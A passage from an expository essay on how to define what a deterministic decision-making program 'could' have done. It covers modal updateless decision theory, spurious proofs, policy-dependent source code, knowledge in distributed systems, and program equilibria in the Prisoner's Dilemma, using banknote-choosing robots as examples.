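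The names refer to what logicians call models of PA. A model is a collection of objects for which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but there are stranger ones in which some statements have different truth values. A statement is provable if it is true in every model. Fallenstein treats the models as "impossible possible worlds". An action leads to an outcome if the agent takes the action in at least one model and the outcome occurs in every such model. In the second row of the table, there are no models where the agent takes the action. In the third, there are such models, but the outcome is not the same in all of them. This would happen, for example, with an agent whose reward for each action depended on whether PA is consistent.

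### Modal updateless decision theory

Fallenstein tests the definition on an agent that uses the same kind of proof. The agent follows a version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The theory evaluates a choice by supposing that the agent's algorithm makes that choice everywhere the algorithm runs. This version is called modal because it is written in a logic with a symbol for "it is provable that", which is a modal operator.

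```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i:
        if "I take action i" provably implies outcome j, take action i
if nothing has been found, take a default action
```

This agent has no separate chicken rule. It starts with the best outcome, which does much the same work, as in Benson-Tilsen's theorem.

With the two notes, the best outcome is $10. Suppose the robot first considers taking the $5. Taking the $5 really yields $5, so a proof that it yields $10 would amount to a proof that the robot doesn't take it. The robot therefore takes the $5 only if PA proves that it doesn't. Since PA is sound, there is no such proof, and the robot goes on to take the $10. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So PA doesn't prove that the robot leaves the $5, and by Fallenstein's definition taking the $5 leads to $5,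 as we wanted.

Now suppose the robot checks the $10 first. It immediately finds that taking the $10 yields $10, and stops. PA can verify this and so proves that the robot doesn't take the $5, which means the definition gives no answer about the $5. Both versions of the robot take the $10, and they differ only in which action they check first. It is hard to believe that this difference determines whether there is a fact about what taking the $5 would have yielded.

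Fallenstein calls an agent and its world "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome. In that case, modal updateless decision theory always takes an action that leads to the best available outcome:

1. Let i be the best action, and let j be the outcome it leads to.
2. Suppose the search found a proof that some action implies a better outcome than j. Every action leads to something, so the logic doesn't rule this one out. It would therefore lead to the better outcome, and i would not be the best action.
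3. So the search gets as far as j. There it stops at i at the latest, since i provably implies j.
4. Whichever action it stops at also leads to j. Because the logic is sound, the agent actually gets j.

The robot that considers the $10 first is not covered, since one of its actions leads to nothing. Fallenstein adds a second case for such agents. If some action provably implies the best outcome, the search stops at that outcome, and the agent gets it.

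Fallenstein calls the theorem "rather trivial", which is fair, since the agent is judged by its own standard of which actions lead to which outcomes.

### No answer for ordinary programs

The definition does much worse with the programs we started with. The first robot's run has six lines, and PA can verify the calculation in each one. Written out formally, the trace is a proof that the robot takes the $10, and hence that it doesn't take the $5. The definition therefore gives no information about what would have happened if it had taken the $5. The second robot, a chess program, and any other program that halts have the same problem, because PA can prove the result of every finite computation. Modal updateless decision theory avoids it only when its behaviour depends on a fact that PA can't prove.

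An observer could try treating a program's behaviour as unproved if the proof is longer than some limit. But nothing about the robot determines the limit, and it would have to be very low for a program as short as the first robot's.

Fallenstein thinks it is sometimes better to return an error than a wrong answer. For example, if all we have is a formula for an agent that always takes its third action, and another for its world, we may be unable to tell which parts of the world depend on the agent.

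A simpler test does return wrong answers. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares asks for a procedure that identifies the best action available to any agent in any environment. His candidate, GlobalUDT, runs the search above on another agent's code, without checking whether that agent provably avoids the action. Soares tries it on a program that always returns Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never returns Med, "if it returns Med, it gets 3" is also provable. GlobalUDT therefore recommends Med if it evaluates Med before High. It would likewise recommend the $5 to the first robot if it evaluated that note first.

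GlobalUDT does give the right answer about an agent that runs the same search itself, because predicting that agent requires knowing that PA is consistent. But Soares notes that this depends on the observer's axioms. An observer who uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is consistent, and so can again get the wrong answer about the agent. Fallenstein's definition has a similar weakness. An observer with stronger axioms can prove that the robot that considers the $5 first doesn't take it, and the definition then no longer gives an answer about the $5. The robot is the same in both cases, so what it "could have" done depends on what the observer can prove. This conflicts with at least the spirit of Worley's third demand.

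### A box that checks for proofs

Fallenstein also found a case where the definition gives a definite answer that seems wrong. In a version with money, a robot can take either a $10 note or a sealed box. The box is empty if PA proves that the robot doesn't take it, and otherwise contains $100.

If PA proves that the robot doesn't take the box, then it doesn't. So any robot that takes the box gets $100, including one that grabs it without reasoning. But a robot that follows modal updateless decision theory takes the $10. The argument uses Löb's theorem again, where P is the statement "if the robot takes the box, then PA proves that it doesn't".

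1. Suppose P is provable. Then it is also provable that if the robot takes the box, it gets nothing.
2. The search stops at the $10 note at the latest, since taking it provably yields $10. So the robot takes the box only if it has proved that the box yields $100 or $10.
3. If it has, then PA has proved two different amounts for the box, and so proves that the robot doesn't take it.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

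So the robot can't take the box, because if it did, PA would have proved something false. PA also proves that taking the box yields nothing. It doesn't prove that the robot leaves the box, because then the robot would have had a proof that taking the box yields $100, and would have taken it. Both of Fallenstein's conditions hold, so taking the box leads to getting nothing. The case also counts as fully informative, and the robot's choice counts as optimal under the theorem.

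The definition goes wrong because the robot takes the box only in nonstandard models of Peano arithmetic (PA), which contain a "proof" that it doesn't, and the box is built to be empty in exactly those models. The argument doesn't apply to a robot with stronger axioms, but someone could build a similar box for that robot.

### Judging by what a different agent would have achieved

An observer can avoid impossible worlds by comparing the robot with other robots. A program that consists only of "return take $5" would get $5 at this desk, and running it involves no contradiction. Fallenstein calls this a physical counterfactual, because it describes what would happen if someone put a different agent in the same place.

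Such comparisons are easier to reason about and support stronger theorems. They apply to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal updateless decision theory does at least as well as any given rival on such a problem, if its axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and gets.

But another agent's success doesn't always show that a given agent could have done better. Suppose a machine pays $10 to any program whose choice differs from what the first robot's code returns. A program that takes the $5 gets paid, but the first robot never does. If its code had returned "take $5", the machine would have compared "take $5" with itself and still paid nothing. Fallenstein therefore thinks we really care about what would happen if the same agent acted differently, even though a different agent is easier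 to analyse.

Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the comparison also hides most of the difficulty. When we describe a decision problem and then try out different agents in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and surroundings with a hole where the agent goes. An agent inside the world doesn't start with that division. Demski and Garrabrant accept that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals, but they think this still leaves a process to explain, because people do *something* when they take the $10. A person who imagines taking the $5 may even think "I'd have to be blind!" and still choose sensibly.

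### Changing one fact of logic

Soares and Fallenstein consider two ways of supposing that the same algorithm returns something else. One is a proof search like the one above, which they try on the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. It first looks for an action that provably yields 3 and finds none, because the copies always match. It then finds that cooperating provably yields 2, and cooperates. The search doesn't need to be given the locations of the copies, since any proof about the outcome has to account for them. But it fails on the program that always returns Low, and it can't handle chance.

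The other attempt uses a causal graph with a node for the agent's algorithm and intervenes on that node. This method can handle chance. For example, if the other player copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

These figures depend on the graph being right, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for drawing it. A change to the agent's algorithm clearly affects a program that copies its output, but the effect is much less clear for a program that only tends to agree with it, or one that relies on a rough model of it. We would need to know which laws of logic fail when an algorithm returns something it doesn't return, and what else fails with them. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that such questions have meaningful answers. Soares also doubts there is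 an objectively correct answer to whether the change should affect one copy of a program or all of them.

### Alternatives that exist only for the ignorant

Jessica Taylor rejects the idea that the same code could have returned something else, and offers two replacements for it. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and takes action X, thinking it could take Y instead. The robot later simulates A and finds that A had to return X, but it would still like to believe that it could have taken Y.

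According to what Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what A returns, so it can reason about "if I take X" and "if I take Y" and use the results to choose. Afterwards, it knows it took X, so every conditional that begins "if I took Y" is trivially true.

Taylor's main worry about this view is that one agent can hardly evaluate another's choice, because they know different things. One commenter replied that whoever knows more is more right. But somebody who knows the code completely has no alternatives left to compare, so this reply doesn't help an observer who wants to say that the robot should have taken Y. The view is also open to spurious proofs, since an agent may become certain of its act too early.

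As a variation, Abram Demski suggested in the comments that an agent could use conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals, and treat them as basic, as Hájek recommends, rather than defining them as ratios of unconditional probabilities. The agent could then have a definite expectation about an action it is certain not to take. This might prevent the spurious reasoning, but the expectations would still belong to the agent.

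### A different act means different code

Taylor's other proposal is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some other program, B, instead of A, and the robot would have found B when it looked. Nothing in this world is contradictory, so we can reason about it as far as we like. Spurious proofs are also no longer a problem, because a proof that A returns X implies nothing about a world where the robot runs B.

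The drawback is that supposing a different act means supposing a different past. What the robot saw when it read its code depends on what it does later. If its code was B, its programmers wrote B, so something about them was different too. Taylor accepts that these differences must trace back to something, perhaps different starting conditions for the universe or a different random event.

Many programs could also serve as B. One commenter proposed the smallest change, a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way to apply the idea. For a robot alone at a desk, it gives the same answer as replacing the output. But Taylor conceded that inserting special cases can be "stupid", and that an environment that examines the code could punish an agent for them.

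Demski raised a related objection about agents that learn. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two paths, and the left one always pays $10. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having code that goes right despite all this experience. The most likely world containing such code might be very different from the real one, and might pay $100 for going right. The agent would then go right for a reward it will never get.

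The two of them discussed agents with exceptions written into them. Demski imagined a series of these, where exception number N makes the agent go right if it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. Suppose that a tenth of the worlds containing such agents are far better than the real one. By around N = 10, one of the agents probably lives in one of these better worlds. Once the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, its history matches that agent's, and going right starts to look excellent. It goes right until its overall rate of going left falls below 90%, and then the cycle begins again. It never learns to go left reliably, because it keeps imitating an agent in a better world. Demski admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

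Taylor answered that holding the code fixed is even stranger, because we then have to imagine that a program which always picks the best path picked the right-hand one when left was obviously best. It is much easier to imagine that the agent had a different goal, or wasn't built to pick the best path. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to discover something like this about its code. Demski then found the proposal more plausible, but still expected it to run into the problem.

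Taylor preferred policy-dependent source code at the time, but later moved back towards nonrealism after modelling the two notes in linear logic, where each assumption can be used only once. The robot begins with a single "start", which it can exchange for $5 and a record of taking the $5, or for $10 and a record of taking the $10. Another rule turns either record into the fact that the robot's code returned that action. There is a valid proof that ends with $5 and another that ends with $10, but the robot can carry out only one. It can't use its code to find out which, because the rule that connects the code to the action requires a record that the robot gets only by acting. An observer who has already run the code knows which proof the robot will carry out.

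## The agent's uncertainty as a fact about its state

In Taylor's linear-logic model, the robot has two options only because it can't yet tell which one its code will make it take. This seems to belong to the inside view, though one person who answered Worley saw no reason why an observer couldn't model subjective uncertainty objectively. Suppose Ben puts a $10 note face down in front of Ann. He knows what it is and knows that she doesn't, so he can report her ignorance without sharing it. If an observer could report a robot's ignorance of its own next act in the same way, self-uncertainty could be part of an outside view.

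### Knowledge defined by local states

Computer scientists have a standard definition of this kind. They needed it for distributed systems, where several computers cooperate by sending messages and each has to act on the limited information it has received. Designers of these systems say things like "once the sender gets the acknowledgement, it knows that the message arrived". Halpern and Moses (1990) tried to make such remarks precise in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. The version below is from the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi.

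An agent's local state is everything stored in it at a given moment, including its place in its program. A run here covers the whole system, so it includes the desk as well as the robot. A point (r, t) is a time t in a run r, and R is the set of runs that count as possible. Agent i knows a fact φ at a point if φ holds at every point of every run in R where i has the same local state. In symbols, with rᵢ(t) for i's local state:

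Kᵢφ holds at (r, t) if φ holds at every point (r′, t′) in R with r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t).

A $5 note lies face up on the first robot's desk, and a second note lies face down. The second note is either a $10 or a $1, so R contains two runs. The camera can't see the second note's value, so line 3 fills in the average of the two possible values, $5.50.

| Moment | Stored if the hidden note is a $10 | Stored if it is a $1 |
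|---|---|---|
| After line 1 | $5, unknown | $5, unknown |
| After line 4 | scores 5 and 5.5 | scores 5 and 5.5 |
| After line 5 | "take the face-down note" | "take the face-down note" |
| After the arm turns the note over | $10 | $1 |

Until the arm turns the note over, the robot's local states in the two runs match at every step. The robot therefore knows that the other note is a $5, which is true in both runs, but not that the hidden note is a $10. It also knows anything else that is true throughout R. If both runs take place on a Tuesday, it knows that it is Tuesday, even though it has no calendar.

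Under this definition, an agent doesn't have to compute what it knows or have any experience of knowing it. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls the definition "completely external" and accepts that a lamp switch in the off position knows that the lamp is dark.

The definition is still useful, because it shows what an agent with limited information can safely do. If the robot must never take a $1 note, it has to leave the face-down note alone even when that note is a $10. Its local state is the same in the run with the $1, so a deterministic program that took the note in one run would take it in the other. Moses proves more generally that if an agent's local state determines whether it acts, and it may act only when some condition holds, then it must know that the condition holds when it acts.

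### A deterministic robot knows what it will do

The same reasoning has an awkward consequence for self-uncertainty. A deterministic program's next act is a function f of its local state. Suppose its local state at some point is ℓ, and f(ℓ) is the act a.

1. At this point, the robot does a.
2. At any other point in R where its local state is ℓ, it does f(ℓ), which is a again.
3. So "the robot does a" holds at every point where it has this local state. By the definition, it knows that it does a.

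Moses notes in passing that when an agent's local state determines whether it performs an action, the agent performs the action exactly when it knows that it is performing it.

The result covers later acts too. After line 1 the robot takes in nothing new until it acts, so each local state determines the next. By the end of line 1, it knows that it will take the face-down note, although it hasn't listed its options yet. Before line 1 it may not know what it will take, because its memory is the same whichever notes are on the desk, but this is ignorance about the desk and ends when the robot looks.

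Halpern and Moses use this self-knowledge in an argument about two generals who must attack together or not at all, and whose messengers may get lost. If general A attacks at one point, he also attacks at every other point where he has the same history. Under a correct plan, neither general ever attacks alone, so B attacks at all those points too. A therefore knows that both are attacking.

We can describe the robot as uncertain about its own choice by including less in its local state. Halpern and Moses think there is no single correct account of what a computer knows, and they let the observer choose how much of its history to count. If we count only the line number, the robot at line 5 doesn't know which note it will take, since it takes different notes in different runs. But line 5 uses the scores, and Moses recommends including whatever the agent may use in deciding. The uncertainty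 appears only because the description leaves out scores that the robot has.

Randomness would also restore the uncertainty. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) contrasts deterministic actions with "mixed" steps, in which an agent may do different things in the same local state. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two $10 notes doesn't know which it will take until the coin lands. But we wanted to describe the uncertainty of the first robot, which tosses no coins.

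A third way is to let R include runs in which the robot departs from its program. Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, do this for another reason. In their example, a sender has to get one bit (a 0 or a 1) to a receiver, and every message arrives after exactly five rounds. It should only need to send the bit once. The obvious rule is "if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise, send it". No program can follow this rule:

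- If the program is about to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so the rule forbids sending.
- If the program never sends the bit, it knows that the bit will never arrive, so the rule requires sending.

Changing the test to "if you know that, if you do nothing, the receiver will get the bit" still fails if the inner "if" is read as a material conditional. A sender that is about to send knows that it will, so "you do nothing" is false and the conditional is trivially true, much as in the spurious proofs about the $10 note. Halpern and Moses therefore add runs in which the sender breaks its own rules, rank them as less likely, and ask what happens in the closest run where it does nothing. They also replace knowledge with belief, which depends only on the most likely runs that fit the sender's local state.

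This gives the sender a sensible "if I did nothing", provided somebody specifies which runs are closest. The sender no longer *knows* what it will do, because R contains runs where it does something else. But it still fully believes it will do what it actually does, so it isn't uncertain.

### Counting only what the robot can compute

After line 1, the robot knows its choice only in the sense that anyone who has read "17 × 23" knows the answer. The information determines the answer, but nobody has done the multiplication. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi add a second kind of knowledge that takes this computation into account. They split the local state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. Given a statement φ and the data, A returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written Xᵢφ, if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes". "No" means the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is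 false, and "?" means the agent can't work out whether it knows φ.

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* calls K implicit knowledge and X explicit knowledge. For example, someone who intercepts an encrypted message may have all the information needed to determine its contents, and so know them implicitly, but have no practical way to read it without the key.

The first robot can be given a small routine that answers "Will I take this note?" by looking up the stored best option. It returns "Yes" if the option matches, "No" if it doesn't, and "?" if nothing is stored yet. Asked about the face-down note, the routine returns "?" after each of lines 1 to 4 and "Yes" after line 5. The robot knows implicitly all along that it will take the note, but knows it explicitly only from line 5.

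Self-uncertainty is then the gap between K and X that exists when the robot's information determines its action but its routine can't report that action. Anyone with the code and the trace can find this gap, and already knowing the outcome doesn't change where they find it.

The original robot, however, has no such routine. Its six lines choose a note but don't answer questions, so an observer has to add the routine. Different routines give different results. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers always agree with K. A routine that always returns "?" is sound, but with it the robot never finds out what it does. Another sound routine could, immediately after line 1, carry out lines 2 to 5 on the stored notes and return "Yes".

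The model also requires every algorithm to finish within one round, the basic unit of time, whose length the observer sets for convenience. If a round is only long enough for one line, the faster routine isn't allowed, and the robot remains uncertain until line 5. If a round is long enough for four lines, the routine is allowed, and the robot is uncertain only until it has seen the notes. How long the robot is uncertain therefore depends partly on the round length the observer chooses.

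Another drawback is that algorithmic knowledge, as *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* points out, has no interesting logical properties unless we restrict the algorithms. An agent that implicitly knows p, and implicitly knows that p implies q, also implicitly knows q, but this need not hold for algorithmic knowledge.

Adding even modest rules about what an agent can work out can remove its uncertainty. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) considers the rule that anyone who can efficiently compute two quantities can also efficiently compute their sum. Applying such rules without limit produces a being that can efficiently compute anything. The robot would need only the rule that if it can work out what one line stores, it can work out what the next line stores. Four applications of this rule take it from the notes to its choice, which removes the uncertainty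 again.

Even with the best choice of routine and round, the gap isn't unique to decisions, since the second robot and a calculator have one too.

### Reading a machine's states as probabilities

A routine that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" can't express being 70% sure. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when an observer may treat the states of a physical system as probabilities. Their machine has internal states y and inputs s, and a rule for how it changes state. An interpretation of the machine consists of:

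- a set of hidden states h that the outside world might be in;
- a model κ(h′, s | h), the probability that the world moves from h to h′ and produces the input s;
- an interpretation map ψ(h | y), the probability that a machine in state y gives to h.

From these, an observer can calculate what the machine expects before an input arrives. Let J(h′, s | y) be the probability that it gives to the input s and the new hidden state h′ together, which is the sum of ψ(h | y) × κ(h′, s | h) over all h. Let P(s | y) be the probability that it gives to the input alone, which is the sum of J over all h′. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can go from y to y′ on input s, every h′ satisfies

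J(h′, s | y) = P(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′).

The belief that goes with the new state has to be the one a perfect reasoner would reach from the old belief and the input using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence.

For a two-state example, suppose someone puts a new note face down on a glass desk every round, a $10 or a $1 with equal probability. A camera under the desk reports "10" or "1". The machine goes into state T after a "10" and state O after a "1", whatever its previous state. In the model, the camera is right 80% of the time. Under the map, the machine gives the $10 a probability of 80% in T and 20% in O.

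We can check the condition for a report of "10". Before the report, the probability that the note is a $10 and the report is "10" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability that the note is a $1 and the report is "10" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of the report is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the $10 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the $1, which matches. The calculation for a report of "1" is the same with the notes swapped.

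If we keep the model but say that T stands for 90%, the condition fails, because 0.5 × 0.9 is 0.45. If we also change the model so that the camera is right 90% of the time, then 90% is consistent. Nothing in the machine makes one figure a better interpretation than the other. Virgo and colleagues accept that choosing an interpretation always involves a decision by the observer, though they leave open that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, might settle which interpretation is correct. The model doesn't have to be true of the actual desk, since a reasoner can be consistent while being wrong about the world.

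If the machine could jump to either state on either input, the condition would require the belief after the jump to be the same in both states, so the states could not record anything about the notes.

It also excludes the change that self-uncertainty requires. Between line 1 and line 5, the first robot calculates without receiving anything informative. We can represent this as a single input, a clock tick, that is certain to arrive whatever the robot is going to do. Let h be the note the robot will take, which stays the same throughout. Then P = 1 and J(h, tick | y) = ψ(h | y), so the condition becomes ψ(h | y) = ψ(h | y′), which means the robot's belief about its act can't change from one line to the next.

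An observer may therefore call the robot 70% sure of its act on every line, or certain on every line, but not 70% sure at first and certain after some arithmetic. An exact Bayesian reasoner learns only from new inputs, not from calculation. This problem is separate from whether a deliberating person can assign probabilities to their own acts. We could split the robot between lines 4 and 5 and treat the scores as inputs to the second half. Its belief could then change when the scores arrive, but only because it had been uncertain about an input it had not yet received, like the whole robot before it looks at the desk.

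### Adding a goal

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the theory to machines that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only clues about the state of the world. The extension adds a set of actions and a reward for each action in each hidden state, and the model κ now also depends on the action. For each belief, the optimal policy π* picks the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight.

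A machine in state m has a fixed output ω(m). On Biehl and Virgo's definition, an observer can interpret it as solving the problem if its beliefs satisfy the consistency condition and, in every state,

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The machine always does what would be best given the belief that the interpretation assigns to it. Biehl and Virgo call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent. They use a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978 to prove that non-trivial cases exist. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states, and the machine switches from one action to the other when that number crosses 0.1188.

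An arm added to the two-state machine takes the face-down note in state T and a face-up $5 note in state O. If the camera is right 80% of the time, the face-down note is worth 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $1 = $8.20 on average in T and $2.80 in O. Both notes are replaced every round whatever the arm does, so only the immediate reward matters. Given only its state, the machine therefore earns as much on average as it can.

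But we could also say that the camera is right only 20% of the time and that the machine wants as *little* money as possible. The face-down note is then worth $2.80 on average in T and $8.20 in O, so the machine still makes the best choice in both states. Its two states and two outputs fit both an agent that wants more money and has a good camera and an agent that wants less money and has a bad one. The machine never observes the rewards, which are only part of our interpretation.

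Biehl and Virgo check the interpretation of a system as an agent against the system's internal workings, whereas Dennett, with his "intentional stance", asks whether treating the system as an agent improves our predictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops that check and interprets only outward behaviour, so it can't tell the two banknote robots apart.

In Biehl and Virgo's theory, the machine can be uncertain about the note but not about what it will do. Its state fixes its output, just as in the proof that a deterministic robot knows its own act. The observer compares actions by evaluating the formula for π*, which the machine might not do.

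### What the observer has to choose

These definitions mostly satisfy the first two of Worley's demands. They apply to lamp switches and two-state machines, so they don't appeal to experience. An observer can also use them without knowing the output in advance, because the proof that a deterministic robot knows its act doesn't depend on which act it is, and the observer can record the routine's answers during the run.

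Worley also didn't want the account to rely on an observer's uncertainty. The choice of R matters here because it can affect what an agent knows. In Moses's example, Alice sends Bob a message that arrives one step later. When it arrives, she knows he has it if R contains only runs where every message arrives in one step, but not if R includes runs where messages get lost, even though Alice, Bob and the message are the same in both cases.

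If an observer fills R with every run they personally can't rule out, R depends on the observer's own uncertainty. They can avoid this by building R from a stated description of the program, the camera and the notes that may be on the desk. Two people who accept that description will agree about what the robot knows, even if only one of them has looked under the note. The description leaves open which notes are on the desk, but R never has to contain a run in which the same program does something different with the same notes.

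The choice of interpretation map is harder to defend, because it can reverse the goal attributed to a machine. Biehl and Virgo's conditions are best read as a test of whether a description of beliefs and goals is allowed, not as a way to find the right one.

The reply to Worley is therefore correct about the face-down note, since the robot's ignorance of it is an objective fact once R is fixed. The reply is much weaker for the robot's own act. Under the standard definition, the robot is not ignorant of its act, while under the algorithmic one, how ignorant it is depends on the added routine and the length of a round. The reply also does not remove Worley's original irritation, since a local state at a point is just a precise way to specify what somebody knew at a particular time.

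## What an observer can learn from source code before the program runs

Worley's second demand rules out any account of decisions that relies on knowing a program's output before it runs. The demand would be trivial if nobody could ever have such knowledge. Two well-known theorems about computation do not imply this, though they can seem to. They also do not support the further claim that a program "could" do several things because nobody can foresee which one it will do.

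### No single method for every program

A program halts if it eventually stops. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker that always answers this question correctly.
2. We can use it to build a program called Contrary. Given the code of any program, Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own code. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
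3. Now give Contrary its own code. If the checker answers that Contrary halts, it loops forever, and if the checker answers that it loops forever, it halts. The checker is wrong either way.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property that depends only on a program's outputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no method can tell, for every robot, whether it takes the $5 note. Given any program Q, one can build a robot that first runs Q and then takes the $5. This robot takes the $5 exactly if Q halts, so a method that worked for every robot would also solve the halting problem.

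An observer would therefore need more than an ordinary computer to predict the output of every program, and "no hypercomputation" was a good name for the demand. But the theorems only rule out a single method that works for all programs, and leave open how much an observer can learn about a particular one.

We can tell from the first robot's code that it takes the largest note on the desk, however many notes there are, as long as there is no tie. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell whether two programs always behave alike, but we can check that these two robots do by going through the 21 rows of the second robot's table. If a program has a time limit, we can always find out what it does by running it for that long.

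An observer can sometimes learn a program's output without running it. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can work out the answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, without doing all the additions. It would be strange if an account of decisions failed because an observer knew a shortcut like this. The second demand makes more sense if it allows observers to foresee the output but forbids the account from depending on it.

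### A robot that defies its forecast

Contrary defeats the checker by using the checker's answer about itself. We can build a robot that does the same with a forecast of its own choice:

```
1. forecast <- the note named on the screen
2. return "take the other note"
```

If the screen shows $5, the robot takes the $10, and if it shows $10, the robot takes the $5, so no forecast on the screen can be correct. But someone who knows the code and what the screen will show can write a correct forecast on paper, as long as the robot doesn't see it.

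Amanda Askell's note *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a human version of this case. A machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, including those of a rebel called Bob, as long as he doesn't see its prediction. If Bob learns that someone thinks he is at least 50% likely to do something, he won't do it, and if he learns that the probability is lower, he will. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

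Askell traces the problem to three assumptions:

- Some process always predicts correctly, whatever it is predicting.
- Some process always does something other than what a prediction of its behaviour says.
- Someone can run the two together, with the prediction as the rebel's input.

These can't all be true. In the halting problem, we give up the first. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller tries to kill their own grandfather, people usually give up the second. Askell is inclined to accept that we can't always predict people like Bob, even with full information about them, and doubts that this should worry us much, since the prediction itself affects what they do.

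A probabilistic forecast doesn't help with Bob, because he never does what he was told was likely. It can help with a robot that defies forecasts more gradually. Suppose a robot takes the $5 with probability 1 − p when told it will take it with probability p. A forecast of 50% is then correct even if the robot sees it.

Hiding the screen is not enough if the robot has the predictor's code and can run it. A predictor that works by following the robot's steps will reach the point where the robot runs the predictor, which follows the robot's steps, and so on forever. A limit on the robot's search prevents this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a program of this kind called AntiBot. With banknotes, it would work like this:

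```
1. search for a proof, at most k characters long,
   that this program takes the $5
2. if there is one, return "take $10"
3. otherwise return "take $5"
```

If there were a proof, in k characters or fewer, that the program takes the $5, the robot would find it and take the $10, so the proof's conclusion would be false. So if the proof system is sound, the search finds nothing and the robot takes the $5. "This program takes the $5" is then true, but its proof is longer than k characters. That proof checks every text of up to k characters and shows that none of them is a proof of the statement. An observer with enough time can therefore predict what the robot will do, but the robot can't, because its search stops at k characters.

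### Whether "could" means that nobody can foresee it

The essay *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* proposes that a decision algorithm "could" make different choices in the sense that its choice can't in general be known in advance, though its author published the essay as a draft without endorsing it. It argues that the algorithm can't in general contain a routine that reports its choice in advance, because it could run the routine and then do something else. Other people can't in general know the choice in advance either, because that would solve the halting problem.

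The words "in general" matter in both arguments. Algorithms could be built to defy their own forecasts, but most aren't, and the essay acknowledges that some run a routine that determines their choice and then return that choice. The outside argument concludes that nobody can foresee what a particular program will do because no method works for every program, but this doesn't follow. A commenter on the essay makes the same objection, noting that people can prove many things about specific algorithms.

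Taking "could" to mean "unforeseeable" also gives the wrong answers about our examples. We know that the first robot will take the $10, yet "take $5" is in its memory with a score beside it, and the arm would carry out that command. Under the proposal, the robot would lose this option as soon as someone read its six lines. Nobody can say offhand what a calculator will display for the product of two 1,000-digit numbers, but the calculator still has no choice of answers. The robot that defies its screen is harder to forecast than the first robot, although it doesn't compare options.

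The essay discusses a student who decides not to study for an exam because the result is already fixed. The essay is right that the student has made a mistake, but we can explain the mistake without assuming that the grade is unforeseeable. The grade depends on whether the student studies, even if the teacher can foresee it. The teacher may foresee a fail because they foresee that the student will go to the beach instead of studying.

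### Three ways to read an opponent

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which the players themselves have to learn from source code. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code, and the programs then play on the players' behalf. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the players can read each other's code, there are at least three ways to make cooperation stable.

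The simplest method is to compare the programs' texts. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. This method requires no understanding of the code, but it is fragile, because an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect.

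Programs can also simulate each other, but if each always runs the other, the simulations nest without end, like the predictor and the robot. Caspar Oesterheld's remedy is to add some randomness. For example, a program might cooperate outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always get 2. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average.

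The third way is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
1. search for a proof, at most k characters long,
   that the other program cooperates with me
2. if there is one, return "cooperate"
3. otherwise return "defect"
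```

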